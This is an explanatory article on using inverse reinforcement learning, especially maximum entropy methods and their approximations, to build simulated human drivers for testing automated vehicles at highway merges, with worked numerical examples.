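# Inverse reinforcement learning for simulating human drivers at highway merges

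## Highway merging and the need for simulated human drivers

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring people's preferences from their behavior. Researchers apply these methods to recordings of people driving to estimate how much a driver cares about making progress, having a smooth ride and keeping clear of other cars. They use the estimates to build simulated drivers, then test automated vehicles among them on a virtual road.

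Merging onto a highway is a hard case for this kind of test. Two cars approach the same piece of road, and the drivers have a few seconds to settle who goes first, signaling almost entirely through how their cars move.

### A single merge

Venkatesh, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Connected and Automated Vehicles in Mixed-Traffic*, reduced the merge to a form simple enough to compute with. An automated vehicle travels on the main road while a human-driven vehicle comes up the ramp. Their paths meet at the conflict point. A control zone begins some way upstream of it on both roads (70 metres, in their simulations), and inside this zone the planning software under study drives the automated vehicle. Nobody steers. Each car has a position $z$ along its own road and a speed $v$, and the only choice at each moment is the acceleration $u$, which is negative for braking. With time cut into steps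 of length $\Delta T$, the car moves according to

$$z_{t+1} = z_t + \Delta T\, v_t + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta T^2 u_t, \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t + \Delta T\, u_t .$$

Venkatesh and colleagues write these equations for the automated vehicle, with a time step of 0.2 seconds. In one step, a car that starts at 10 m/s and accelerates at 1 m/s² covers 2.02 metres and reaches 10.2 m/s. A simulated human driver can use the same equations, along with a rule for choosing $u$, called the driver model.

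A ramp car is 50 metres from the conflict point, travelling at 10 m/s, and a main-road car is 70 metres away at 14 m/s. If neither driver changes speed, both cars arrive in five seconds. If only the ramp driver changes speed, accelerating at 1 m/s² gets the ramp car to the conflict point after 4.1 seconds, with the other car still 12 metres short of it. Braking gently at 0.5 m/s² gets the ramp car there after 5.9 seconds, with the other car already 12 metres past. Both manoeuvres are physically easy, and which one happens depends on the two drivers and what each expects of the other.

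A driving-simulator experiment gives some idea of how people decide who merges first when no rule decides it for them. In each trial, two participants each controlled the pedals of one car on a Y-shaped track, with no right of way and no means of talking to each other. Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov (2026), in *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior*, analysed 962 of these trials that ended in a completed merge. The car on course to arrive ahead tended to go first. Less obviously, for a given projected lead, the faster car was less likely to go first. One possible explanation is that a faster car with the same projected lead starts further back, and so looks like the one that is behind. The human collision rate was 2.83%, but this doesn't indicate the rate on real ramps, since nobody in the experiment could get hurt.

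### Why recordings and live drivers are not enough

The easiest way to test an automated vehicle at a merge is to replay recorded traffic around it. Suppose a main-road driver in the recording held 14 m/s because the car on the ramp yielded. If the automated vehicle takes the ramp car's place and merges first, the recorded car will still hold 14 m/s and may drive into it. The 2025 paper *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* describes replay as "inherently non-reactive" for this reason.

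*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested replay in 2,636 scenes from nuPlan, a large collection of recorded driving. The automated vehicle took a path that differed from the one in the recording, while everyone else followed the recording. The automated vehicle and a replayed road user collided in 83.46% of the scenes and came within half a second of colliding in 98.14%. Zhang and colleagues deliberately selected departures that would force other traffic to respond, so these percentages do not measure how often replay fails in general. They do show that replay fails where drivers have to respond to one another, as they do at a contested merge.

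Zhan, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *INTERACTION Dataset*, consider replay better suited to tests in which the other cars would have moved the same way whatever the tested car did, for instance because the tested car has no right of way. An automated vehicle that always waited on the ramp could pass such a test but would be of little use in dense traffic.

Live drivers do react, but *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2021) describes other problems with using them in tests. Realistic driving simulators take a lot of money and time, and people may still drive differently in them than on the road. A simple top-down display is cheaper but less realistic, since it gives participants no sense of risk. Testing an unproven controller in real traffic could create unsafe situations even under close supervision,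 which is both an ethical and a practical problem. The encounters that matter most for safety also rarely occur naturally, so observing them in ordinary traffic would take a long time.

The remaining option is to use simulated drivers, who react to the vehicle and cannot be injured. In this set-up, which engineers call closed-loop simulation, the simulated drivers respond to the vehicle's actions, and the vehicle then has to deal with their responses.

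According to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026), popular traffic simulators rely on replay or on simple rules such as the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its own speed and from the distance and relative speed of the car ahead. Such rules capture important features of aggregate traffic but are poor at reproducing the variety among individual drivers. Some newer benchmarks no longer use them. For example, *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces the rule-following cars of an earlier benchmark with ones that learned their behaviour from data.

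### Two jobs for a driver model

A driver model can be used in two places. One is the automated vehicle's planner, the software that chooses what the vehicle does next. Before choosing an acceleration, the planner uses the model to predict how the other driver would respond to it. In an on-ramp example from *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026), the planner has to infer whether an approaching car will yield. When the car does not, the planner delays the merge until the lane is safe.

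The driver model is also used in testing, where it takes the human's role and controls its own car for the whole encounter. Mohammad and colleagues add a further use in safety assessment, where the model serves as a benchmark of human behaviour to compare with the vehicle's.

A model that predicts people well for the next second may still simulate them poorly over ten. A planner can discard a poor prediction a fraction of a second later, when it detects what the other driver really did. In a simulation, a small error puts the simulated driver's car in a slightly odd position, the next action starts from there, and the errors can build up. A bad model in the planner can make the vehicle do something annoying or unsafe, while a bad model in the test can let the vehicle pass when it shouldn't, or make it fail against behaviour that no person would show.

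### Reading a driver's priorities

IRL offers one way to fill either job. It begins with features, each a measurable property of a stretch of driving, such as squared acceleration or closeness to another car. A weight says how much the driver minds each feature, and the weighted features add up to a cost:

$$C = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_k f_k .$$

The modeller assumes that the driver acts to keep $C$ low. Much of the literature uses a reward that the driver keeps high, which is $C$ with its sign reversed. Venkatesh and colleagues give their automated vehicle a cost with three features: squared acceleration, squared shortfall from the speed limit, and a term that penalises both cars being near the conflict point at the same time. The weights are 1, 10 and 1,000, but they are a poor guide to the features' relative importance because the features have different units.

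A human driver's reward function is difficult to write by hand. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) try this for a merge by awarding a point for any action that brings the two cars' speeds closer together and deducting one for any action that moves them further apart. This captures the need to match the traffic's speed but omits the need to keep a safe distance from the cars ahead and behind. Each term added to the function has to be tuned against the rest. IRL instead looks for the weights that best explain demonstrations, which are recorded stretches of human driving.

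In the merge above, suppose the ramp driver cares about only two things, the seconds it takes to reach the conflict point and closeness to the other car, and picks the option with the lower weighted total. Suppose also that going first scores 2 for closeness and yielding scores 1, and that each second has a weight of 1. If closeness also has a weight of 1, going first totals 4.1 + 2 = 6.1 and yielding totals 5.9 + 1 = 6.9, so the driver goes first. If closeness has a weight of 3, the totals are 10.1 and 8.9, so the driver yields. IRL works backwards, inferring the weights from the choice. An observer who sees the driver yield can conclude that the weight on closeness is above about 1.8. One merge gives only a bound, so estimating the weight takes many demonstrations and some further assumptions about how people choose.

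Venkatesh and colleagues extend the same assumption from one driver to many. Their method is attractive for testing because, if weights distinguish one driving style from another, changing the weights should produce drivers ranging from conservative to aggressive, including some who are not in the recordings.

### Recorded traffic and measures of danger

Three datasets of recorded traffic are used often in this work. The oldest is NGSIM. The Federal Highway Administration's *Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) Vehicle Trajectories and Supporting Data* lists sites on two California highways, US 101 and I-80, where synchronised cameras filmed traffic. The I-80 site includes an on-ramp at Powell Street, which makes it useful for studying merging. But the highway recordings, from 2005 and 2006, cover only 45 minutes per site, and the raw data contain collisions that never happened and accelerations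 that no car could achieve.

Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (2018) report those faults in *The highD Dataset* and offer a cleaner alternative, filmed from drones over German highways. It covers 110,000 vehicles in 16.5 hours of recordings from six sites. Zhan and colleagues describe highD as including car-following and lane changes but not ramp merges, which limits its use here. Their own INTERACTION dataset has about 133 minutes of video from two merging sites, with 10,933 vehicles. Part of the video shows forced merges, where a lane ends and the driver has to move over. Zhan and colleagues also judge near-collisions to be very rare in both NGSIM and highD, so weights learned from either dataset mostly reflect uneventful driving.

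Because crashes are rare, engineers also assess encounters that don't end in one. *Surrogate Safety Measures from Traffic Simulation Models* includes time to collision among the best measures for this. Time to collision is the number of seconds until two cars would touch if both kept their current speeds. The time gap is how long the following car, at its current speed, would take to cover the space to the car in front. Suppose a ramp car joins the main road at 10 m/s, 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 14 m/s. The following car closes at 4 m/s, so the time to collision is 12 ÷ 4 = 3 seconds, while the time gap is 12 ÷ 14, or about 0.86 seconds. If the ramp car had joined at 14 m/s, the time to collision would be infinite, but the time gap would still be 0.86 seconds. The second merge therefore looks safe by time to collision, even though the following driver would have little time to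 react if the front car braked.

Before the cars share a lane, a better measure is the time each needs to reach the conflict point, which is its distance from that point divided by its speed. Zhan and colleagues count two cars as interacting when these times come within three seconds of each other. In the example at the start, the two times were equal.

### What the dispute is about

Some researchers model a merge as a game, in which each driver's best action depends on what the other does, rather than as one driver minimising a private cost function. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) surveys work that treats on-ramp merging as this kind of negotiation. *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* (Song, 2026) reviews an early version in which the ramp driver chooses whether to merge or wait,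 the main-road driver chooses whether to give way, and the payoffs are based on time to collision. Song criticises many IRL driver models for lacking a formal account of how each driver anticipates the other, and combines the two approaches by learning the payoffs of such a game from data.

Other researchers doubt the weighted cost itself. Rahmani and colleagues review models in which drivers aim for a level of risk that feels acceptable, or gather evidence until they are sure enough to act, as well as networks that copy recorded driving without inferring its purpose.

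These camps disagree on three questions. The first is whether a driver's cost weights can be inferred from their driving at all, since, as Arora and Doshi point out, many different costs can explain the same behaviour, even a cost of zero everywhere. The second is whether simulated drivers built from inferred weights behave like people. Siebinga and colleagues found that one such model chose the right manoeuvre in only 40% of its predictions. The third is what a safety test against simulated drivers can show. Venkatesh and colleagues report safe merges in all 5,000 simulated encounters in one of their settings, but how well that result applies to a real ramp depends on the answers to the first two questions.

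## How weights are recovered from observed driving

To turn a bound on a weight, such as the 1.8 for the yielding ramp driver, into an estimate, researchers need a model of how drivers' choices depend on the weights. They also need a procedure that adjusts the weights until the model's driving resembles the recorded driving.

A weighted cost is attractive mainly because it has few parameters to learn. A cost with six features has six weights, while even a small neural network has hundreds. People can also interpret the weights. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learned the route preferences of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers and converted the weights into seconds of driving time. Each extra road segment, for example, added the equivalent of 1.4 seconds to a route, whatever the segment's length. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with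 Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) keeps its cost linear to make it interpretable, even though it uses a separate module to predict how other road users will react.

A modeller can also apply the same weights to roads where nobody recorded the driver, such as one with a shorter ramp or faster traffic, and compute the least costly trajectory there. In *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020) learned weights from 150 pairs of cars meeting at the entries to one roundabout. The predicted trajectories were off by an average of 6.6 cm for new pairs at the same roundabout and 7.2 cm at merges with a different road layout. The error of a neural network that learned its own features rose from 1.5 to 4.7 metres. Wu and colleagues suspect that the network had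 too little data, a problem that also affects anyone modelling a single driver. The weights transferred less well for cars that were not interacting with others, where the error rose from 0.21 to 0.74 metres.

### From matching features to a probability for every trajectory

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, started with the simplest version of the problem, in which the observed behaviour is optimal and the observer may know what the agent would do in every situation. They showed that many rewards would make such behaviour optimal, and characterised all of them.

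Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an imitator can do without the true reward. Their algorithm may never find it, yet it produces behaviour that scores nearly as well as the expert's by the expert's own, unknown standard. The trick is to match features. Write $f(r)$ for the list of feature values of a trajectory $r$, $\theta$ for the list of weights, and $\theta^\top f(r)$ for the weighted sum, which is the cost $C$ from before. Let $\tilde f$ be the average feature values over the demonstrations. If the imitator picks trajectories with probabilities $p(r)$ such that

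$$\mathbb{E}_p[f(r)] = \tilde f ,$$

then its average cost is $\theta^\top \tilde f$, the same as the expert's, whatever $\theta$ happens to be.

Matching a driver's averages is good enough for an imitator that only has to perform well. It is not enough for a simulated human, because very different drivers can share the same averages. Suppose a driver chooses among three trajectories with squared accelerations of 0, 1 and 4, and the average over many recordings is 1. The driver may have picked the middle trajectory every time, or the gentlest one three times out of four and the harshest one otherwise.

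Ziebart and colleagues settled the matter with the principle of maximum entropy: among all the probability distributions that match the features, take the one that is otherwise as noncommittal as possible. Entropy, $-\sum_r p(r)\log p(r)$, measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Maximising it under the two constraints, that the probabilities add up to 1 and that the features match, means finding the stationary point of

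$$-\sum_r p(r)\log p(r) \;-\; \mu\Big(\sum_r p(r) - 1\Big) \;-\; \theta^\top\Big(\sum_r p(r) f(r) - \tilde f\Big).$$

Here $\mu$ and $\theta$ are Lagrange multipliers, the standard device for optimising under constraints. Setting the derivative with respect to each $p(r)$ to zero gives $-\log p(r) - 1 - \mu - \theta^\top f(r) = 0$, and therefore

$$p(r) = \frac{\exp(-\theta^\top f(r))}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_r \exp(-\theta^\top f(r)).$$

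The multipliers that enforce the matching are therefore the weights of a cost function. Trajectories of equal cost are equally probable, and each additional unit of cost divides the probability by about 2.7. The normaliser $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the three-trajectory example, the weight is 0.27, and the driver picks the gentle, middle and harsh trajectories 48%, 36% and 16% of the time.

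The same formula turns the bound from the merge into an estimate. With the weight on time fixed at 1 and a weight $w$ on closeness, going first has a cost of $4.1 + 2w$ and yielding has a cost of $5.9 + w$, so the odds of yielding are $\exp(w - 1.8)$ to one. If a driver yields in seven out of ten such merges, $w$ is 1.8 + log(7/3), or about 2.65. The three merges in which the driver went first no longer contradict the model and instead help determine the estimate.

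The overall size of the weights now matters too. Doubling all of them doesn't change which trajectory the driver prefers, but it makes the driver choose that trajectory more consistently. Some versions of the model have a separate number for this consistency. Wu and colleagues fix that number at 1, so the size of the weights sets the consistency instead.

The maximum entropy model assigns probabilities to whole trajectories rather than building them up one decision at a time. Ziebart and colleagues explain why with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which begin with the same turn. If each turn is a separate choice between equally good options, the route that branches off alone gets a probability of 50% and the other two get 25% each, although the driver has no reason to favour that route. The maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third.

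### The learning rule

It remains to find the $\theta$ for which the features match. This is the same $\theta$ that makes the demonstrations most probable. The average log-probability of the demonstrations is $-\theta^\top \tilde f - \log Z(\theta)$, and its slope with respect to the weights is

$$\mathbb{E}_p[f] - \tilde f ,$$

the expected features minus the observed ones. The learning rule is to take a small step in that direction, recompute the expectation, and repeat:

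$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\big(\mathbb{E}_p[f] - \tilde f\big),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. If the model accelerates harder than the recorded driver, the expected squared acceleration is too high, the difference is positive, and the weight on acceleration goes up. The model then accelerates less. When the features match, the difference is zero and the weights stop moving. With the exact expectation there is only one peak to climb, so a bad initial guess costs time but doesn't spoil the answer.

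The correct order of the subtraction depends on whether the model is written with rewards or costs, and the two are sometimes confused in the literature. Ziebart and colleagues use rewards, so their observed minus expected is correct. Le and Malikopoulos (2022), in *A Cooperative Optimal Control Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, use costs but also print observed minus expected, although the sentence introducing their formula gives the opposite order. Gradient ascent using the printed formula would raise the weight on acceleration whenever the model was already too gentle.

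Most of the computation goes into $\mathbb{E}_p[f]$, an average over everything the driver could have done. For taxi routes, Ziebart and colleagues could compute it on a network of more than 300,000 road segments by working backwards from the destination, much as route planners do. The routes predicted by their learned cost function shared 78.8% of their distance with the real ones, compared with 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. The best other method that learned from the same data reached 77.7%, so most of the gain came from learning a cost function and only a little from the maximum entropy assumption.

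A merging car's position, speed and acceleration vary continuously rather than from segment to segment. Dividing them into a grid quickly becomes impractical because the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the situation. Studies that apply the model to pedals and steering therefore approximate the expectation, and the choice of approximation affects the recovered weights.

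### Replacing the average driver by the best one

Venkatesh and colleagues generate their simulated ramp drivers with a technique from Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard (2015), *Learning Driving Styles for Autonomous Vehicles from Demonstration*. The technique was originally meant to make self-driving cars more comfortable by having the car learn its owner's style from a period of manual driving and then drive itself that way.

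Kuderer and colleagues represent a trajectory as a spline, a chain of polynomial pieces that join smoothly. This reduces a continuous path to a short list of numbers that an optimiser can adjust. Nine features then describe the path. They cover the comfort of the ride (acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes), how well the car keeps to its desired speed and its lane, and its distance from other vehicles. The weights come out of a loop of six steps:

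1. Compute the nine features of every demonstration and average them, which gives $\tilde f$.
2. Choose initial weights.
3. For each demonstration, start from the same state as the recorded car and find the spline with the lowest cost under the current weights.
4. Compute the features of these best splines and average them.
5. Subtract the observed average from this one and move the weights a small step in the direction of the difference.
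6. Return to the third step, and stop when the weights have settled.

The shortcut is in the fourth step. The rule calls for the average features over all possible trajectories, each counted according to its probability, and the loop substitutes the features of the single most probable trajectory:

$$\mathbb{E}_p[f] \approx f(r^*), \qquad r^* = \arg\min_r \theta^\top f(r).$$

Using the single best trajectory as the driver's expected behaviour replaces an intractable average with an optimisation problem that trajectory planners routinely solve. Le and Malikopoulos use this approximation for an automated vehicle that has to estimate, during the merge itself, how much the human driver cares about a shared goal compared with their own. But the maximum entropy model was meant for people who usually pick good trajectories and sometimes pick worse ones, and the approximation treats the driver as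 always minimising the cost exactly.

Kuderer and colleagues recorded about eight minutes of driving per person on US highways. The weights settled after about 30 rounds of the loop, and for two users the learned costs reproduced each driver's accelerations and jerks. The method's main strength is probably that it needs so little data. The experiment is weaker as evidence about how people drive, because acceleration and jerk are among the features the loop is designed to match. Kuderer and colleagues acknowledge that no choice of weights fits the observed features exactly.

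### One acceleration, worked through

A much smaller problem shows both how the loop works and where an exact fit can fail. A driver is 5 m/s below the desired speed and picks a constant acceleration $a$, which they hold for two seconds. At the end they are $2a - 5$ away from the desired speed. The cost has one feature for comfort and one for speed:

$$C(a) = \theta_a a^2 + \theta_v (2a - 5)^2 .$$

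Setting the derivative to zero gives the best acceleration. It depends only on the ratio of the weights, $k = \theta_v/\theta_a$:

$$a^* = \frac{10k}{1 + 4k} .$$

A driver who accelerates at 1 m/s² therefore has $k = 1/6$, and one who accelerates at 2 m/s² has $k = 1$. Doubling the acceleration multiplies the ratio by six, so a modest difference in driving can correspond to a large difference in weights. An acceleration of 2.5 m/s² would reach the desired speed exactly. No positive weights can produce a harsher acceleration, because it would increase discomfort and overshoot the desired speed. One observation determines only the ratio, since weights of 1 and 6 produce the same acceleration as weights of 2 and 12.

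Now suppose the loop doesn't have this formula to invert and has to find its way from a starting guess of $\theta = (1, 1)$, with comfort first, while the recorded driver accelerated at 1 m/s². With these weights the best acceleration is 2 m/s², so the expected features are $2^2 = 4$ and $(4-5)^2 = 1$. The observed features are 1 and 9. The difference is $(3, -8)$: the model is too harsh and gets too close to the desired speed. A step of size 0.05 changes the weights to

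$$\theta = (1, 1) + 0.05 \times (3, -8) = (1.15,\ 0.6),$$

and the best acceleration falls to about 1.69 m/s². The next three rounds give 1.19, 0.89 and 1.09, and the swings around 1 keep shrinking after that.

This works because the driver did the same thing every time. Suppose instead that they accelerate at 1 m/s² on half of the occasions and at 2 m/s² on the other half. The observed features now average 2.5 and 5. An exact minimiser always picks the same acceleration in this situation, and no single acceleration produces both averages. Matching the first requires 1.58 m/s², which gives about 3.4 for the second feature instead of 5. The loop can therefore keep adjusting the weights indefinitely without closing the gap.

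The full maximum entropy model can match both features exactly. For this cost, it gives the acceleration a normal distribution, and the weights $\theta = (0.8,\ 0.3)$ set the mean to 1.5 m/s² and the standard deviation to 0.5 m/s². The model determines the size of the weights as well as their ratio, because the size reflects how much the driver varies. The shortcut loses that information. The misfit that Kuderer and colleagues report could come from an inconsistent driver, which the shortcut cannot accommodate, or from another cause, such as a missing feature.

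### Two other approximations

Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, look only at the neighbourhood of each demonstration. They approximate the cost there by a quadratic, after which the sum over all trajectories becomes a bell-curve integral with a known answer. In terms of costs, the log-probability of a demonstration is then approximately

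$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\, g^\top H^{-1} g + \tfrac{1}{2}\log|H| - \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi ,$$

where $g$ is the slope of the cost at the demonstration, $H$ its curvature and $d$ the number of action variables. The first term favours weights under which the slope is small, so that the demonstration lies near the bottom of a valley in the cost. The second favours weights that make the valley steep. Nobody has to solve a planning problem along the way. In the acceleration example the cost is quadratic to begin with, so this method would find 0.8 and 0.3 exactly.

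The driving also needs to be only locally optimal. Levine and Koltun give the example of someone who takes every turn perfectly on a route that is longer than necessary. Methods that assume the whole trip is optimal will distort the weights to account for the detour. In a simulated navigation task where the true reward was known, Levine and Koltun's method recovered the right behaviour from locally optimal examples, while the original maximum entropy algorithm failed to do so regardless of the number of examples.

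They also taught a simulated car three driving styles from sixteen 13-second demonstrations: an aggressive driver who cuts others off, an evasive one who keeps clear, and a tailgater. The learned aggressive driver averaged 158.1 km/h, compared with 158.2 for the human driver, and spent 12.5 seconds close in front of other cars, compared with 16.7. The learned tailgater was less accurate, averaging 97.5 km/h compared with 115.3. These results used a nonlinear reward, so they are better evidence for learning from little data than for the plain weighted sum.

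At a merge, going first and yielding are separate local optima, with collisions between them. When a driver yields, the local expansion can be used to infer how smoothly they like to brake, but it can't use their decision to yield instead of going first, because it considers only trajectories close to the one they drove. Levine and Koltun acknowledge that their method does not use the fact that an example is the best overall, even when it is. *Diversity in Action* (2020), which learns the cost functions of several interacting agents at once, nevertheless favors the local expansion because it accounts for the curvature of the reward.

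Wu and colleagues go back to the average itself and estimate it from samples. For each demonstration they generate a set of trajectories $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_K$ with the same start and goal, and weight each by its probability under the current $\theta$:

$$\mathbb{E}_p[f] \approx \frac{\sum_m \exp(-\theta^\top f(\tau_m))\, f(\tau_m)}{\sum_m \exp(-\theta^\top f(\tau_m))} .$$

Only the weighting changes from one round to the next, so the method can generate the samples once, which takes about a minute. The sampler first finds collision-free paths, then smooths them until a real car could follow them, and finally gives each path a range of speeds. When two cars are heading for the same point, it generates some speeds for passing first and others for yielding, so the samples cover both choices. A last step evens out the samples so that no kind of driving is over-represented merely because the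 sampler produced many similar trajectories.

This makes the result depend on the sampler. For instance, the sampler discards paths that collide, so the weights never reflect a comparison between the driver's actual path and one that ends in a crash. That is a reasonable simplification for predicting ordinary driving, but it is relevant to testers interested in what happens near a crash.

Wu and colleagues compared the three approximations on the roundabout data, using the same six features for each. They tested the learned weights on new pairs of cars, first at the same roundabout and then at merges with a different layout.

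| Approximation | Average error, same roundabout | Average error, other merges | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best trajectory | 0.14 m | 0.17 m | 21 hours |
| Local expansion | 0.14 m | 0.16 m | 90 minutes |
| Sampling | 0.066 m | 0.072 m | 5 minutes |

Sampling does better on every measure, and the difference in training time is large enough to matter in practice. The single-best-trajectory method is slow because it must solve a new planning problem for every demonstration in every round. All the errors are small in absolute terms, perhaps partly because the sampled trajectories share the recorded car's goal as well as its start.

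Wu and colleagues also report that the real trajectories were more probable under their weights than under the other methods' weights. This comparison favours their method, because they computed the probabilities over trajectories from their own sampler and only their method had learned its weights from such samples. The distances in the table are better evidence, though they still come from a single research group comparing its own method with its own implementations of two older ones.

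For cars that were interacting, the learned weights were 1 for forward acceleration, 0.102 for the shortfall from the speed limit, 0.022 for a measure of how closely the two cars' distances to the conflict point coincide, and 0.002 for lateral acceleration. Wu and colleagues conclude that people care most about forward acceleration. But they had put the features on the same scale by dividing each one by its largest value in the data. A single extreme value can shrink the rest of a feature's values, so that the feature needs a larger weight to have the same effect. The ranking therefore reflects both the drivers' preferences and the scaling.

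Kuderer and colleagues learned a separate set of weights for each driver. Wu and colleagues pooled everyone who came through the roundabout and describe the result as an average, so their ranking does not represent any particular driver. If half of those drivers pushed in and the other half hung back, the pooled weights would describe one moderately inconsistent driver.

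## From one set of weights to a range of driving styles

Pooled weights produce only one simulated driver, but an automated vehicle has to merge among people who drive differently. A modeller can create more drivers by changing the weights by hand or by learning a separate set from each person or group. Changing them by hand is easier, but the modeller must then choose how far to change the weights and how many drivers of each kind to include.

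### How a weight decides who goes first

Suppose a ramp driver can go first or yield, and wants to avoid three things: effort (hard acceleration or braking), speed loss (driving more slowly than they would like) and closeness to the other car. The scores for each option are as follows.

| Option | Effort | Speed loss | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going first | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Yielding | 2 | 9 | 1 |

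If effort and speed loss each have a weight of 1 and closeness has a weight of $c$, the costs are

$$C_{\text{go}} = 4 + 1 + 6c = 5 + 6c, \qquad C_{\text{yield}} = 2 + 9 + c = 11 + c .$$

Going first has the lower total when $c$ is below 1.2. For a driver with $c = 0.5$, the totals are 8 for going first and 11.5 for yielding, so the driver goes first. For a driver with $c = 3$, they are 23 and 14, so the driver yields. The two drivers differ only in how much they mind closeness, yet an automated vehicle on the main road might have to brake for the first and could keep its speed with the second.

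The weight on speed loss can also reverse the decision. A driver with $c = 3$ still goes first if their weight on speed loss is above about 2.1. This driver dislikes getting close to other cars but is in a hurry. Someone who watches a single merge would call both this driver and the one with $c = 0.5$ aggressive, and could not distinguish them by who went first.

The same driving style can also lead to different decisions in different merges. If the ramp car starts further ahead, so that going first scores only 3 for closeness, the threshold rises from 1.2 to 3. A driver with $c = 2$ yields in the original merge and goes first in the new one. This is the main advantage of weights over a script that makes a car always yield or always push in.

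So far, each driver picks the cheaper option every time. Under the maximum entropy model, the driver with $c = 0.5$ goes first with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(11.5 - 8)}} \approx 0.97 .$$

Dividing all three weights by ten shrinks the difference in cost from 3.5 to 0.35, and the probability falls to 0.59. The driver with $c = 3$ almost never goes first with the original weights, but does so 29% of the time with the smaller ones. The ratios between the weights therefore set the driving style, and their overall size sets how consistently the driver follows it. A tester may want to vary both, because a driver who usually yields but sometimes pushes in is harder to anticipate than one who always pushes in.

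The mix of drivers in a test also depends on how the modeller picks the weights. In this example, if the modeller draws $c$ evenly from 0 to 2, 60% of the drivers prefer to go first. If the modeller draws it evenly from 0 to 10, only 12% do, even though both ranges run from aggressive to conservative.

### One angle from egoistic to altruistic

Two studies from the University of Delaware create simulated drivers for merges by changing weights. In the earlier one, Le and Malikopoulos use IRL to learn a driver model from NGSIM recordings of ramp merges, then change its weights to make the driver more egoistic or more altruistic. The simulated car holds a constant speed until it is 120 metres from the conflict point, and the driver model controls it over those last 120 metres.

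The automated vehicle's software doesn't know these weights. What it estimates during the merge is the driver's social value orientation, a measure from psychology of how a person weighs a shared outcome against their own. Le and Malikopoulos write the human driver's cost as

$$C = \cos\varphi \; C_{\text{own}} + \sin\varphi \; C_{\text{shared}} ,$$

where $\varphi$ is an angle between 0° (purely egoistic) and 90° (purely altruistic). They assume that every real driver falls somewhere in between. The driver's own cost has two features, squared acceleration and squared shortfall from the speed limit, with weights of 1 and 5. The shared cost is a penalty for a possible collision:

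$$C_{\text{shared}} = \frac{10^7}{p_1^2 + p_2^2 - r^2} ,$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two cars' distances from the conflict point and $r$ is a safety threshold. The penalty becomes large only when both cars are near the conflict point at the same time. With both cars 50 metres away it is at least 2,000, and with both 20 metres away it is at least 12,500. For comparison, driving 10 m/s below the speed limit adds 500 to the driver's own cost.

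Dividing the whole cost by $\cos\varphi$ leaves the driver's preferences unchanged and gives $C_{\text{own}} + \tan\varphi \, C_{\text{shared}}$, so $\tan\varphi$ plays the same role as $c$ in the go-or-yield example. The threshold of 1.2 corresponds to an angle of about 50°, and the drivers with $c = 0.5$ and $c = 3$ have angles of about 27° and 72°. The angle describes the relative weight of the two costs but not how consistent the driver is.

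The word "egoistic" is slightly misleading here because the shared outcome is avoiding a collision, which selfish drivers want too. A driver at 0° would ignore the other car completely, even at the risk of a crash. The angle measures how close a driver is willing to get to the other car.

The software estimates the angle by applying the loop from Kuderer and colleagues to the last two seconds of driving, split into 20 short segments. It learns a single angle instead of nine weights, and adjusts it only once per 0.1-second time step so that the calculation can keep up with the merge.

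The automated vehicle then sets its own angle to 90° minus the estimate. If it estimates the human driver's angle at 30°, it uses 60° for itself, so it gives way more readily to an egoistic driver. It chooses its actions by model predictive control, which means it plans two seconds ahead by minimising a cost, carries out the first action of the plan, and then plans again.

Le and Malikopoulos report two simulated merges. The egoistic driver accelerated towards the conflict point, and the automated vehicle slowed to let that car through. The altruistic driver braked to a stop near the conflict point, and the automated vehicle sped up and went first. The automated vehicle responded sensibly both times, but two merges are too few to show how well the method works across a range of drivers. Stopping completely is also an odd way to yield on a highway, where slowing a little would usually be enough.

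A single angle may also misrepresent some drivers. The hurried driver from the earlier example, who dislikes being close to other cars but dislikes losing speed even more, would probably look egoistic because the software keeps the balance between speed and comfort fixed.

In *Optimal Weight Adaptation of Model Predictive Control for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Le and Malikopoulos (2022) dropped the angle and instead estimated the driver's separate weights at an intersection without traffic lights. Only the ratios between the weights affect the best plan, so they fixed the weight on closeness at 1,000 and let the weights on acceleration and speed each range from 0.01 to 100.

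A wide range of weights is poor evidence of a wide range of driving. The ratio of the speed weight to the acceleration weight can run from 1/10,000 to 10,000. In the earlier example of a driver who is 5 m/s below the desired speed, those ratios produce accelerations from 0.001 to 2.5 m/s². Ratios from 0.01 to 10 already cover accelerations from 0.1 to 2.4 m/s², so the rest of the range makes almost no difference.

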